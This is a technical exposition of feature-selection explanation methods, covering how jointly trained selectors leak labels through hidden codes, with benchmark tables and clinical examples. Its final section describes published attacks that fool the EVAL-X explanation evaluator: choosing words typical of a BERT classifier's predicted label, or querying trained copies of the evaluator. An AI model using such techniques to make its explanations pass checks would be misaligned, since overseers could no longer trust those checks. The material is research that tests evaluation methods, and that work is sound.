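Each dataset uses two formulas, and the sign of x₁₁ determines which one applies. In the A/B dataset, formula A produces the label when x₁₁ is negative and formula B produces it otherwise. The A/C and B/C datasets work the same way.

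Suppose a record in A/B has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and a negative x₁₁. Formula A gives U = 2, so the label is 1 with probability 12%. If x₁₁ were positive, the probability would depend only on x₃ to x₆ instead of x₁ and x₂. It would be 73% if the squares of x₃ to x₆ added up to 3.

A correct explanation therefore contains x₁₁ and the features of the formula that applies, for a total of three features for A and five for B or C. It also meets Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition for a selector without leakage, because the choice of features depends only on x₁₁, which the explanation shows.

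### How the switch drops out

Suppose the selector shows only x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative, and only x₃ to x₆ when x₁₁ is positive. A predictor trained alongside the selector can learn to apply formula A whenever it receives x₁ and x₂. For the record above, it would still predict 12%, as if it had seen x₁₁. A predictor that used only the values of x₁ and x₂ would have to allow for both formulas. Formula B produces a 1 about 55% of the time, so this predictor would predict about 34%.

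Jethani and colleagues give a clinical example in which a model predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin measures injury to the heart. If the result is abnormal, heart images help show how severe the disease is. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector could show heart images for some patients and chest X-rays for others without showing the troponin result that determined which mattered.

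This is harder to notice than the height and hair color code because the features shown are relevant, so a doctor would see a sensible explanation with one thing missing.

Lemma 2 in the same paper generalizes the example. It assumes that the label's distribution follows a decision tree, with a different set of features at the end of each branch, and that the penalty grows with every feature shown. The joint objective then favors explanations that leave out any feature used only for branching.

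The proof compares two selectors. One shows every feature along the path through the tree, and the other shows only those at the end of it. The predictor can identify the right formula in both cases, so the log-likelihood is the same, but the shorter explanation has a lower penalty. With INVASE's penalty of λ per feature, leaving out x₁₁ lowers the penalty by λ on every record. This establishes that the full explanation isn't the best solution, but not that the shorter one is, because some code with even fewer features might do better.

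### How often each method showed the switch

Jethani and colleagues trained each method on 10,000 records and tested it on another 10,000. The table gives the share of test records for which the explanation included x₁₁.

| Method | A/B | A/C | B/C |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BASE-X | 35.0% | 24.5% | 27.2% |
| INVASE | 41.1% | 47.2% | 37.6% |
| L2X | 24.3% | 31.2% | 61.5% |

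REAL-X trains its predictor on random masks, so the predictor can't learn which formula goes with which selection. The other three methods train the selector and predictor jointly, and they often left the switch feature out of their selections.

If joint training had reached the lemma's shorter solution, the rates for those three methods would be zero. Jethani and colleagues attribute INVASE's rates to incomplete training. L2X has no penalty, so its training objective doesn't favor dropping the switch when there is room for it. L2X selected four features per record on A/B and A/C and five on B/C. Random selection would have included the switch 36% of the time with four features and 45% with five. L2X included it less often than chance on A/B and A/C.

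The next table compares INVASE and REAL-X by AUROC, first with each method's own predictor and then with EVAL-X.

| Dataset | INVASE, own | REAL-X, own | INVASE, EVAL-X | REAL-X, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B | 0.803 | 0.782 | 0.740 | 0.774 |
| A/C | 0.806 | 0.805 | 0.783 | 0.804 |
| B/C | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.868 | 0.873 |

When scored with its own predictor, INVASE beat REAL-X on all three datasets, though only barely on A/C. Anyone choosing by predictive performance would have picked the method that omitted a relevant feature more often than not. With EVAL-X, REAL-X scores higher on all three, but by only 0.005 on B/C, even though INVASE omitted the switch from 62% of its explanations there. An omission may barely affect the score even when the evaluator can't use the code.

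REAL-X showed the switch every time, but 10.7% of the features it showed on A/B were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Its penalty weight on that dataset was a quarter of INVASE's, which makes it easier for any feature to be selected. When Oosterhuis and colleagues reran the benchmark, REAL-X again showed the switch every time, but 41.9% of the features it showed on A/B were irrelevant, which implies that it showed about seven of the eleven features on average. In that rerun, L2X and INVASE each showed the switch for about 56% of the A/B records, well above their rates in the 2021 paper, but INVASE showed it less often than before on A/C. The exact percentages therefore depend a good deal on the details of each experiment.

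### Leakage with the switch in view

A method can select the switch and still leak. Oosterhuis and colleagues also tested TabNet, a network for tabular data that selects features and makes predictions in one model. It selected the switch for 99.7% of records on A/B. In a separate experiment, they tested the same methods on a problem small enough to work out the limits of selection without leakage.

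This problem has ten binary features in five pairs, and the label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. If one member of a pair is 0, the other doesn't matter, so each feature acts as a switch for its partner. Because there are only 1,024 possible inputs, Oosterhuis and colleagues could closely approximate the lowest error that a selector without leakage can reach for any average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, TabNet and REAL-X all had errors below this limit. TabNet predicted perfectly from two features, which is impossible if the predictor uses only their values.

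REAL-X could beat the limit even though its predictor never trains on the selector's masks. The earlier example with two binary features and their sum shows one way. A predictor trained on random masks predicts 1.5 when given only a 1, 0.5 when given only a 0, and 1 when given nothing. The selector can show a 1 when both features are 1, a 0 when both are 0, and nothing when they differ. The average squared error is then 0.125, with an average of half a feature shown per input. Always showing the first feature gives an error of 0.25 and uses twice as many features. The selector achieves the lower error by using the answer to choose whichever features bring the predictor's ordinary prediction closest to it, without the predictor having learned a code.

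Oosterhuis and colleagues' own method, SUWR, prevents this by starting with every feature hidden and revealing features in rounds. Each selection depends only on the values already revealed, and a revealed feature stays in the explanation. On the benchmark, SUWR therefore has to reveal x₁₁ before its selections can depend on which formula applies. It revealed the switch for every record and consistently selected it first. On A/B it found 98% of the relevant features, although 20% of the features it revealed were irrelevant. Its AUROC of 0.810 was higher than that of any of the four leaking methods, which Oosterhuis and colleagues attribute to leakage giving a method many more ways to overfit.

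The restriction means the first choice has to be made blind, so it can't adapt to the individual record. Choosing features in many small rounds also takes a lot of computation on large inputs.

### A blank that means warm weather

Ellinson and colleagues attribute the omission to a simpler code that depends on the value used for hidden features. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days, so temperature is the switch. A selector can show the temperature on cold days and replace it with a fixed value, such as zero, on warm ones. The predictor then only has to learn that this value means "20°C or above".

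This code is more general than the one in Lemma 2 because it doesn't need the rest of the explanation to reveal anything. Lemma 2 requires each branch to use a different set of features, but a fixed blank works even when the branches use the same features or when the switch determines the label by itself, as in another of Ellinson and colleagues' examples, where a shop sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. Their result also covers numerical labels and any number of classes, whereas the one-feature lemma in the 2021 paper requires at least as many features as classes.

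They define a switch as a feature that affects the label only through the range its value falls in. To prove that a joint objective can favor leaving it out, they start with the intended selector, which always shows it, and make two changes:

1. The selector hides the switch whenever its value falls in one chosen range.
2. The predictor treats a blank in that position as meaning that the value is in that range.

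Records outside the range are unaffected. Records inside it get the same predictions as before because the exact value never mattered, but their explanations each have one fewer feature. The prediction loss stays the same and the penalty falls, so the intended selector was not the best solution.

Any range works, so the pair can use the most common one. If 70% of days are warm, it can hide the temperature on those days without losing accuracy. On the benchmark, x₁₁ is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the pair can hide it 50% of the time.

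Ellinson and colleagues call this a lower bound on the achievable rate of misidentification, meaning that a jointly trained method can hide the switch at least half the time. A particular method may hide it less often, since training may never find the code. The achievable rate can also be higher than 50%, and on this benchmark the code in Lemma 2 hides the switch on every record.

### Random draws in place of blanks

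Hide&Seek, Ellinson and colleagues' own method, keeps joint training and changes what goes into the gaps. A hidden temperature gets a real temperature from some other day, so the predictor can't recognize it as a blank. The selector gives each feature a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z = m × x + (1 − m) × x̂,

where x is the true value and x̂ is a random draw from that feature's values in the training data. The penalty is proportional to the sum of the mask values. A feature counts as selected if its mask value is above 0.5.

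The table shows median results from 20 runs. The last three columns give the share of relevant features that each method found.

| Method | Switch shown | A/B | A/C | B/C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 100% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| REAL-X | 100% | 98% | 88% | 91% |
| INVASE | about 51% | 90% | 83% | 90% |
| L2X | about 58% | 44% | 53% | 53% |

INVASE's figures fit the predicted code well. On A/B, a record has three relevant features when x₁₁ is negative and five when it is positive. A method that omitted only the switch, and only when it was positive, would find all the relevant features in half of the records and four out of five in the other half, an average of 90%. Omitting it only when it was negative would give 83%. Omitting it half the time regardless of sign would give about 87% on both A/B and A/C. INVASE scored 90% on A/B and 83% on A/C, so it probably selected the switch for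 one sign and omitted it for the other. Ellinson and colleagues also calculate that adding the missing switch back would raise the share of relevant features INVASE found to at least 99.8% on every dataset, so it omitted almost no other relevant features.

L2X's 58% switch rate is much weaker evidence about leakage, because L2X had learned next to nothing on A/B. It had to select five features per record. It found 44% of the relevant features, and 65% of the features it selected were irrelevant. Choosing five features at random would give about 45% and 64%. With a million training records instead of 10,000, L2X found 83% of the relevant features.

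Besides its random draws, Hide&Seek differs from INVASE in its continuous masks, its much smaller networks, and its penalty, which starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time. Averaged over these three datasets and three without a switch, Hide&Seek found 98% of the relevant features with this penalty schedule, but only 78% when the penalty grew linearly.

An earlier experiment by Senetaire and colleagues gives clearer evidence that the random draws themselves help. They compared different ways of filling the gaps on the same three datasets, keeping the rest of the model as similar as possible. With random draws, the model selected the switch as soon as it could show as many features as were relevant. With a fixed value, it was not guaranteed to.

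They also found that fixed values outside −1 to 1 worked much worse on B/C. Jethani and colleagues had recommended a value that the features can never take, so that the predictor can always detect a missing feature, but they used zero in their own experiments.

Predictive performance became a better guide to selection quality once random draws had made the code harder to use. When Ellinson and colleagues varied Hide&Seek's penalty, its AUROC and the quality of its selections tended to rise and fall together. For INVASE, however, the penalty weights with the highest AUROC gave worse selections than the weight they used, which came from the original INVASE paper.

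### What the guarantee assumes

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if the predictor's inputs have exactly the same distribution as the original data, because the predictor then cannot tell replacements from true values. For a fixed set of hidden features, the distributions match when masks are all-or-nothing and the replacements come from the distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones. Hide&Seek does not meet these conditions because it uses continuous masks and draws each replacement independently.

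Drawing replacements independently makes no difference on the standard benchmark, because its features are independent. But replacements could be detectable if the features were correlated. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.9 and four features other than x₁₁ are visible. The true value of x₁₁ will typically be within about 0.35 of what those four would predict, while an independent draw will typically miss by about 1.4, so a predictor could learn to spot many of the replacements.

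Ellinson and colleagues tested this with correlations from 0 to 0.9. Averaged over the three datasets, Hide&Seek showed the switch for at least 99.4% of records at every level. Its predictor apparently didn't learn to exploit the mismatches, although each figure comes from a single run per dataset. INVASE's rate ranged from 5.9%, at a correlation of 0.1, to 84.4%. The low figure is close to the complete omission that Lemma 2 describes, and it confirms that a trained pair can hide the switch far more than half the time.

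Knockoffs, which are replacements that imitate the correlations in the data, did no better than independent draws on the standard benchmark, and on B/C the share of relevant features found fell from 98% to 89%.

The continuous masks raise a different problem, because the predictor can still receive information about a feature that counts as hidden. With a mask value of 0.49, x₁₁ would count as unselected, but its true value would make up almost half of the mixture the predictor received. The sign of that mixture would match the sign of x₁₁ about 74% of the time. Senetaire and colleagues avoid this by making all-or-nothing selections whenever they use random draws.

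Even with all-or-nothing masks and ideal draws, the argument is incomplete because it relies on the set of hidden features being fixed, but the selector chooses that set after seeing the data. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge this problem for knockoffs, and it applies equally to their ideal case.

Suppose there is only one feature, equally likely to be positive or negative, and the label is 1 when it is positive and 0 when it is negative. The selector hides the positive values. Half of the replacements are negative, so the predictor receives a negative value 75% of the time instead of 50%. Any positive value it receives must be a replacement, which shows that the true value was positive. The replacements therefore leak information about the hidden feature even though they all come from the correct distribution.

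But this code is unreliable. When the predictor receives a negative value, there is a one in three chance that it replaced a positive one. The best possible log-likelihood score is therefore about −0.48, whereas replacing the same features with a fixed blank would allow a perfect score of 0. Leakage is still possible with random draws, but hiding the switch reduces accuracy, so the pair does better by showing it unless the penalty is large. This is probably why Hide&Seek shows the switch so reliably under conditions that its guarantee doesn't cover.

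### Credit card clients

Ellinson and colleagues also tested the methods on the records of 30,000 credit card clients. They kept the real features, some of which are highly correlated, such as bills and payments from consecutive months. They generated the labels with formulas A, B and C so that they would know the right answer, and used the client's age as the switch. The table gives F1 scores for the selected features, including results for each formula without a switch.

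| Labels | Hide&Seek | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99 | 100 | 86 |
| B | 67 | 100 | 59 |
| C | 100 | 99 | 69 |
| A/B | 74 | 57 | 62 |
| A/C | 81 | 74 | 66 |
| B/C | 71 | 62 | 52 |

Hide&Seek did best on all three datasets with a switch, but 28% to 39% of the features it selected on them were irrelevant, compared with 3% or 4% on the standard benchmark. F1 covers all the relevant features, so these scores don't show how much of its lead came from age.

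Without a switch, the two methods scored almost the same on formulas A and C, but on formula B INVASE was perfect while Hide&Seek missed a third of the relevant features. If the features kept the order in which Ellinson and colleagues list them, formula B used four consecutive monthly bills. Such bills are often nearly equal, so a few of them may predict the label almost as well as all four, in which case the score would overstate the mistake of leaving one out.

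When Ellinson and colleagues added 89 irrelevant features to the standard benchmark, Hide&Seek lost its lead on two of the three datasets with a switch feature. Its F1 was 70 on B/C, compared with 84 for INVASE, and 66 on A/B, compared with 68 for REAL-X.

Finally, Ellinson and colleagues trained the methods to predict which clients had actually defaulted. INVASE had an AUROC of 0.771, Hide&Seek 0.770 and REAL-X 0.756. Nobody knows which features really determine a default, so F1 can't be calculated for the selected features, and the near tie between INVASE and Hide&Seek doesn't show which one selects better features.

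## Clinical data and explanations made for a chosen class

A selector that sees only the input can signal its prediction of the label, but that prediction can't be better than the input allows. This limit doesn't apply to an explanation made with knowledge of the true label. In *Don't be fooled*, Jethani and colleagues show that with some of the most widely used explanation methods, a few selected features can predict the label better than the whole input can, which they call label leakage.

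Oosterhuis and colleagues use the same term more broadly, for any selector whose choice of features changes the probability of the label beyond what the visible values imply. The height and hair color code leaks the label in their sense but not in the narrower one, because its selector never receives the true diagnosis.

### One ranking for each class

SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM score each feature's importance to one class, which the user chooses. SHAP approximates Shapley values by adding a feature to many subsets of the others and averaging the change in that class's probability. LIME repeatedly hides random parts of the input and fits a weighted sum to the model's probabilities for the class. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class's output. Jethani and colleagues call such methods class-dependent, meaning that the scores for the same input can change when the user chooses a different class.

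A feature that makes the chosen class less likely tends to get a low or negative score, so it is dropped when the user keeps only the top-ranked features. With two classes, the probabilities add up to 1, so SHAP's scores for one class are the negatives of its scores for the other, and choosing the other class reverses the ranking.

Jethani and colleagues give the example of a hospital discharge note that implies a 55% chance of readmission. The note contains the words "pt denies chest pain", where "pt" means patient. The word "denies" lowers the estimated chance of readmission, so an explanation for the class "readmitted" may leave it out. The remaining words look like a report of chest pain, and the estimate rises to 80%.

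If the patient returned to the hospital, this omission raises the log-likelihood score for that note from −0.60 to −0.22. For a patient who stayed at home, an explanation for "not readmitted" would keep "denies" and leave out signs of risk, which would also raise the score. The explanation improves the prediction in both cases because someone chose the class to explain after looking up the outcome.

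### A blood test and an eye color

A small example shows that SHAP itself can do this. Suppose 100 patients each have a blood test result and an eye color, and half of the results are positive. 80% of patients with a positive result are ill, compared with 20% of those with a negative result. Eye color is unrelated to the illness.

With no features visible, each diagnosis has a probability of 0.5. A correct test result raises the probability of the true diagnosis to 0.8, and a misleading one lowers it to 0.2. SHAP's score for the test is therefore +0.3 or −0.3, and its score for eye color is always 0, so eye color ranks first when the test is misleading. The table shows what happens if the explanation contains only the top-ranked feature.

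| Test | True diagnosis | Patients | Feature shown | Probability of true diagnosis, full record | Probability of true diagnosis, feature shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Ill | 40 | Test | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Positive | Healthy | 10 | Eye color | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Negative | Healthy | 40 | Test | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Negative | Ill | 10 | Eye color | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The full record scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.500. The explanation scores 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.5 = −0.317. Accuracy also rises, from 80% to 90% if a coin flip decides the 50–50 cases, although no one could exceed 80% accuracy using the records alone.

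These figures assume an ideal EVAL-X, which can't use a code. The explanation raises the score without one, by withholding misleading evidence. A model trained on these explanations would score even higher, at −0.139, because it would learn that the test appears only when its result is correct and rely on it completely.

Jethani and colleagues prove in their first lemma that, for some class-dependent method and some data, the top-ranked features predict the true label better on average than all the features do. Their proof uses one feature spread evenly between 0 and 1 and another that always equals 0.5. The label is 1 with probability equal to their average. An explanation that shows the first feature only when it favors the true label scores −0.550, compared with −0.650 for the full input.

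### What changes without the true label

The second lemma states that the excess can't occur if the method works from the input alone. The explanation is then a processed version of the input, and processing can't add information about the label. This standard result in information theory is called the data processing inequality, and it also covers encoding.

If an explanation's selected features predict the label more accurately than the full input does, that is therefore a warning sign that the explanation has used the true label. A score no higher than the full input's does not rule out a problem. An explanation that leaks the label can still score below the full input if it hides enough useful features, and the test should miss any explanation that encodes without access to the label.

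A class-dependent method can avoid using the true label by explaining the class that the model predicts. The model computes its prediction from the input, so the second lemma applies. But the explanation may omit evidence against the predicted class. Jethani and colleagues imagine a clinician who starts a shift without time to read all of a patient's notes and reads only the highlighted passages. The model predicts a 52% risk of death, and the highlights explain the class "death". The clinician could miss findings that lower the risk but matter for the patient's care.

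Their third lemma states that, for some inputs, an explanation of the predicted class can make that class look more likely than it is. The proof uses two independent binary features, the first equal to 1 in 80% of cases and the second in 50%. There are three classes, and the first is always the most probable. The explanation shows the first feature if it equals 1 and the second feature otherwise. The last column of the table gives an alternative explanation, which shows whichever single feature brings the prediction closest to the prediction from the full input.

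| Input | Share of cases | Probability of predicted class, full input | With the lemma's explanation | With the closest single feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 40% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 1, 0 | 40% | 100% | 75% | 90% |
| 0, 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0, 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% |

The lemma's explanation overstates the predicted class in half of all cases, while the alternative never does. However, the lemma is a weak objection to class-dependent methods in particular, because hiding a feature replaces its effect with an average over its possible values, which is too high for some inputs. Always showing the first feature, regardless of class, would also raise the 50% in the top row to 75%. The better objection is that class-dependent methods favor the named class, because they rank evidence for it above evidence against it.

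### The inclusion curve

An attribution method ranks features, and the user decides how many to keep, so Jethani and colleagues score the ranking at many cutoffs. They give an evaluator the top n% of each test input's features and plot the log-likelihood score as n rises from 0 to 100, which produces the inclusion curve. They use the same kind of training for the evaluator as for EVAL-X.

The area under the curve, or iAUC, summarizes it in one number:

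iAUC = average over n of [average of log q(y | top n% of x)].

A higher value, closer to zero, is better. Jethani and colleagues compute the score at 13 cutoffs, including 0%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% and 100%, and join the points with straight lines. The ranking makes no difference to the score at 0% or 100%, so methods can differ only between those two cutoffs.

A ranking with a good area doesn't necessarily give the best selection of a given size. Suppose two features predict the label perfectly together but poorly on their own, and a third predicts it almost perfectly alone. The third is then the best single feature, but the other two are the best pair. No ranking can produce both selections, because its top two features always include its top one.

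### Keeping the whole distribution

Jethani and colleagues prove that the ranking with the highest iAUC is the one that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label's distribution given the full input and its distribution given the top n%, averaged over n. The proof assumes that the method can't use the true label and that the evaluator is ideal. The formal goal of per-input selection led to the same divergence for a single subset.

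They call a method distribution-aware if it uses only the input and favors selections that keep this divergence small. REAL-X is one such method. In the discharge-note example, a distribution-aware method would favor selections that keep the estimate near 55%, which would count toward including "denies".

They also introduce two new distribution-aware methods. SHAP-KL computes Shapley values, but instead of one class's probability it uses

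v(S) = −KL( q(y | x) ‖ q(y | x_S) ),

where q is the evaluator's estimate. A feature gets a high score if adding it to subsets of the other features tends to bring the prediction closer to the one from the full input. It doesn't matter which class the feature favors.

For the 100 patients, the divergence is 0.193 when the test is hidden and zero when it is visible. SHAP-KL therefore gives the test a score of 0.193 for every patient, whether or not the result is misleading, and gives eye color a score of zero. The test always ranks first, and the explanation scores −0.500, the same as the full record.

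Exact Shapley values require evaluating every subset of features, so SHAP-KL estimates them from a sample of subsets for each input. FastSHAP-KL trains a network to produce the scores directly. SHAP-KL took 6,348 minutes, more than four days, to explain 2,500 retinal photographs. FastSHAP-KL took about half a minute, after roughly two days of training.

### Heart recordings, retinas and discharge notes

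Jethani and colleagues compared ten methods on three clinical tasks:

- **Heart recordings.** The model detects right bundle branch block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal, from 10-second electrocardiograms. The condition appears in 7.75% of 21,430 recordings.
- **Retinal photographs.** The model grades diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from normal to the most severe form. The collection has 88,702 images.
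- **Discharge notes.** The model predicts readmission within 30 days from 5,926 hospital discharge summaries, balanced between the two outcomes.

Most of the methods that hide features hid 0.08-second segments, blocks of 32 × 32 pixels, or words and parts of words. The seven class-dependent methods were SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, FastSHAP and SHAP-S. SHAP-S replaces the original model with one trained on random subsets of the features, and FastSHAP trains a network to produce SHAP scores directly. The most informative comparisons are SHAP-S with SHAP-KL and FastSHAP with FastSHAP-KL, because the first method in each pair is the class-dependent counterpart of the second.

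The table gives the iAUC when the class-dependent methods explained the predicted class. For comparison, the last row gives the score for ignoring the input and always giving each class a probability equal to its share of the test cases. This score assumes that the heart condition was as common in the test set as in the whole collection.

| Method | Type | Heart recordings | Retinal photographs | Discharge notes |
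|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.075 | −1.400 | −0.634 |
| SHAP-KL | Distribution-aware | −0.073 | −1.596 | −0.618 |
| REAL-X | Distribution-aware | −0.068 | −1.879 | not tested |
| FastSHAP | Class-dependent | −0.088 | −1.851 | −0.627 |
| SHAP-S | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.623 | −0.614 |
| SHAP | Class-dependent | −0.097 | −1.598 | −0.615 |
| LIME | Class-dependent | −0.095 | −1.594 | −0.614 |
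| Grad-CAM | Class-dependent | −0.069 | −1.988 | not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | Class-dependent | −0.128 | −1.443 | −0.635 |
| SmoothGrad | Class-dependent | −0.130 | −1.718 | −0.634 |
| Class shares only | | −0.273 | −1.609 | −0.693 |

Distribution-aware methods had both the best score and the better average on two of the three tasks, but the results don't favor them consistently. REAL-X and Grad-CAM nearly tied for first on heart recordings, then came ninth and last on retinal photographs. On the discharge notes, REAL-X failed to train at any of five settings, and SHAP-S was slightly ahead of SHAP-KL, though their 95% confidence intervals overlap. The proof shows that the best possible ranking is distribution-aware, not that every distribution-aware method beats every other kind, and none of the three methods maximizes iAUC directly.

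The clearest difference in a matched pair came from a further test on CIFAR-10, where SHAP-KL scored −1.008 and SHAP-S −1.461.

### Scores above the full input

Jethani and colleagues then used the class-dependent methods to explain the true label. On all three clinical datasets, the inclusion curves of many of these methods rose above the evaluator's score for the full input. The paper's graphs show the full-input score only as a dotted line, without a number, so the exact size of the excess is unclear.

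The first lemma predicts such an excess, but a poor evaluator could also produce it. The limit in the second lemma is the best possible prediction from the full input, which nobody knows. The dotted line is only the evaluator's estimate of that limit and may be too low.

Suppose an evaluator that sees the full input gives its answers a probability of 99% but is right only 90% of the time, which scores −0.470. With half of the features hidden, it gives its answers a probability of 85% and is right 85% of the time, which scores −0.423. The smaller selection scores higher even though the evaluator predicts less accurately and nothing has leaked.

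Jethani and colleagues use the distribution-aware methods to tell the two causes apart. SHAP-KL and FastSHAP-KL don't use the true label, so any excess in their scores must come from the evaluator. Their curves mostly stayed at or below the line. FastSHAP-KL rose slightly above it on retinal photographs and SHAP-KL did on discharge notes, but by less than the class-dependent methods. Jethani and colleagues conclude that leakage caused most of the class-dependent methods' larger excess. On CIFAR-10, SHAP-S rose above the line but SHAP-KL didn't.

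This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the evaluator's errors are about as large on one method's selections as on another's. Puli and colleagues give an example in which two features determine the label and two are pure noise. The evaluator wrongly predicts 1 whenever it is given only the first noise feature and 0 whenever it is given only the second. A selector that computes the label from the input can then choose the matching noise feature and get a perfect score. An evaluator could therefore look accurate on SHAP-KL's selections and still make large errors on SHAP-S's.

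Jethani and colleagues also compared the evaluator with the original model on full inputs. The AUROCs were nearly identical, at 0.997 for both on heart recordings, 0.951 and 0.947 on retinal photographs, and 0.774 and 0.775 on discharge notes. But AUROC depends only on how a model ranks cases. An evaluator could rank them well and still give probabilities far too confident, which would lower its log-likelihood score.

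The retinal results are the most doubtful. Puli and colleagues cite them as a case where an evaluator's errors let small selections score higher than the full input. Ranganath is an author of both papers. Evaluator error fits FastSHAP-KL's small excess over the full input, which can't be leakage, but Puli and colleagues don't specify whether they also mean the larger excess of the class-dependent methods.

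The choice of test images may have contributed to the problem. In the full collection, 73.5% of the photographs are normal, but Jethani and colleagues tested the explanations on a sample with equal numbers of all five grades, so 80% of the images showed disease. An evaluator that had learned the original proportions would assign far too much probability to the normal grade. If the whole image were hidden, it would score about −2.49 on this sample, compared with −1.61 for giving all five grades equal probabilities. This may be why five of the ten methods scored below −1.61. It could also have lowered the dotted line, since the evaluator would give disease too little probability even with the full photograph. Hiding healthy-looking areas could then improve the score without any leakage.

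Masking can also cause errors in the opposite direction. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) describes a case in which masking unimportant parts of medical images pushed a model's predictions toward "healthy", even though the tumors were still visible. Training with random masking should reduce such errors but may not remove them.

A different control could separate leakage from these errors more directly. For each input, we would draw a class at random according to the evaluator's probabilities and have the same class-dependent method explain that class. If the probabilities are accurate, the method would explain each class about as often as before and produce similar selections, but without using the true label. For the 100 patients, the score would drop from −0.317 to −0.539, below the −0.500 for the full record. If a method's excess on real data disappeared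 in the same way, the evaluator's errors alone couldn't explain the excess.

### Questions about a single class

Class-dependent explanations are still useful when the question is about one class. Jethani and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts which molecules stop a species of bacteria from growing. A chemist may want to know which parts of a molecule make that outcome more likely, and can choose the same class for every molecule, so the choice reveals nothing about any particular molecule. But iAUC doesn't suit this purpose, because it rewards selections that predict whichever label is correct. Jethani and colleagues leave open how to evaluate explanations of a single class.

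For diagnosis, they advise users of class-dependent methods to look at the explanations for all classes, not just the selected one. For the retinal photographs, that would mean comparing five rankings per image, which they acknowledge may be unrealistic.

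## Film reviews and words picked to match a label

An explanation of a model's predicted class can't predict the label better than the full input does, but it can come close by showing only evidence for that class. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) used this to attack EVAL-X, the evaluator that Jethani and colleagues trained on random masks so that it couldn't learn a selector's code. Hsia and colleagues also attacked two scores that rely on the original model.

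The title refers to the economist Charles Goodhart's observation, recounted in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later put the idea in its familiar form, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The worry here is that someone could design a selector to score well on EVAL-X without explaining anything.

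### Words typical of the predicted label

The reviews come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each label. The film collection has 1,600 training reviews and 200 test reviews, averaging 774 tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks). Hsia and colleagues trained BERT to classify the reviews as positive or negative, and it classified 185 of the 200 test reviews correctly (92.5%).

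Their first attack on EVAL-X has three steps (with "word" standing for any token):

1. For each word in the training reviews, divide its frequency in reviews with one label by its frequency in reviews with the other.
2. Run the classifier on a full test review and note the label it predicts.
3. Show the k words in the review with the highest ratios for that label.

If "awful" is four times as common in negative reviews as in positive ones, its ratio is 4 for "negative" and 0.25 for "positive". The selector would therefore favor it when the classifier predicts "negative" and avoid it otherwise. The selector uses only the classifier's label, so any other classifier that gave the review the same label would get the same explanation, even if it had relied on different words.

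The table shows how well EVAL-X predicted the true label from these words. Hsia and colleagues averaged the results over five evaluators trained with different random seeds, and the ± figures show how much they varied between evaluators.

| Words shown | EVAL-X accuracy | EVAL-X AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% ± 6.4 | 0.692 |
| 5 | 77.6% ± 6.5 | 0.865 |
| 10 | 83.7% ± 5.4 | 0.912 |
| 20 | 89.4% ± 2.6 | 0.931 |
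| 50 | 91.7% ± 1.2 | 0.929 |
| 100 | 92.4% ± 0.2 | 0.935 |

Jethani and colleagues had treated a sharp drop from a method's own accuracy to its EVAL-X accuracy as a sign of encoding, without saying how large the drop must be. Hsia and colleagues set the threshold at 10%, which they apply as ten percentage points. Their classifier is 92.5% accurate, so EVAL-X detects the attack if EVAL-X accuracy is below 82.5%. It detects the attack with one or five words but not, on average, with ten or more. At ten words, average EVAL-X accuracy is only 1.2 points above the threshold. The five evaluators vary by much more than that, so some of them probably did detect the attack. From 20 words on, it is much clearer that EVAL-X misses the attack.

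The one-word result is surprisingly low, since anyone with the list of ratios could recover the classifier's label from that word every time. One possible reason is that the highest ratios often belong to rare words. An actor's name that appears in two positive training reviews and no negative ones has an infinite ratio, unless the formula corrects for small counts, but it is weak evidence about a new review. Single words are also unlike the half-masked inputs EVAL-X was trained on.

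The ten-point rule can miss encoding even when nobody is trying to evade it. On the simulated A/B dataset, INVASE left the switch feature out of 59% of its explanations, but its accuracy fell only 4.5 points, from 71.3% with its own predictor to 66.8% with EVAL-X. A fixed threshold works better for handwritten digits, where the jointly trained methods lost 36 to 85 points.

### Words chosen by asking the evaluator

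The second attack uses EVAL-X to choose the words. The attacker gives it one word of the review at a time until its most probable label matches the classifier's, then presents that word as the explanation. EVAL-X predicts the same label when it scores the explanation, so its accuracy with a single word equals the classifier's, 92.5%, as long as every review contains such a word.

An attacker without access to EVAL-X can train copies of it, since the training method is simple and uses the classifier's own training data. Hsia and colleagues trained four copies with different random seeds and used their majority vote to choose the words. They then scored the chosen words with a fifth network, which served as the real evaluator. In the table, the attack's own accuracy is the accuracy of the copies' majority vote on the selected words.

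| Words shown | Attack's own accuracy | EVAL-X accuracy | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.0% | 84.0% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 92.5% | 80.0% | 12.5 |
| 50 | 92.5% | 83.0% | 9.5 |
| 70 | 92.5% | 87.5% | 5.0 |
| 100 | 92.5% | 91.0% | 1.5 |

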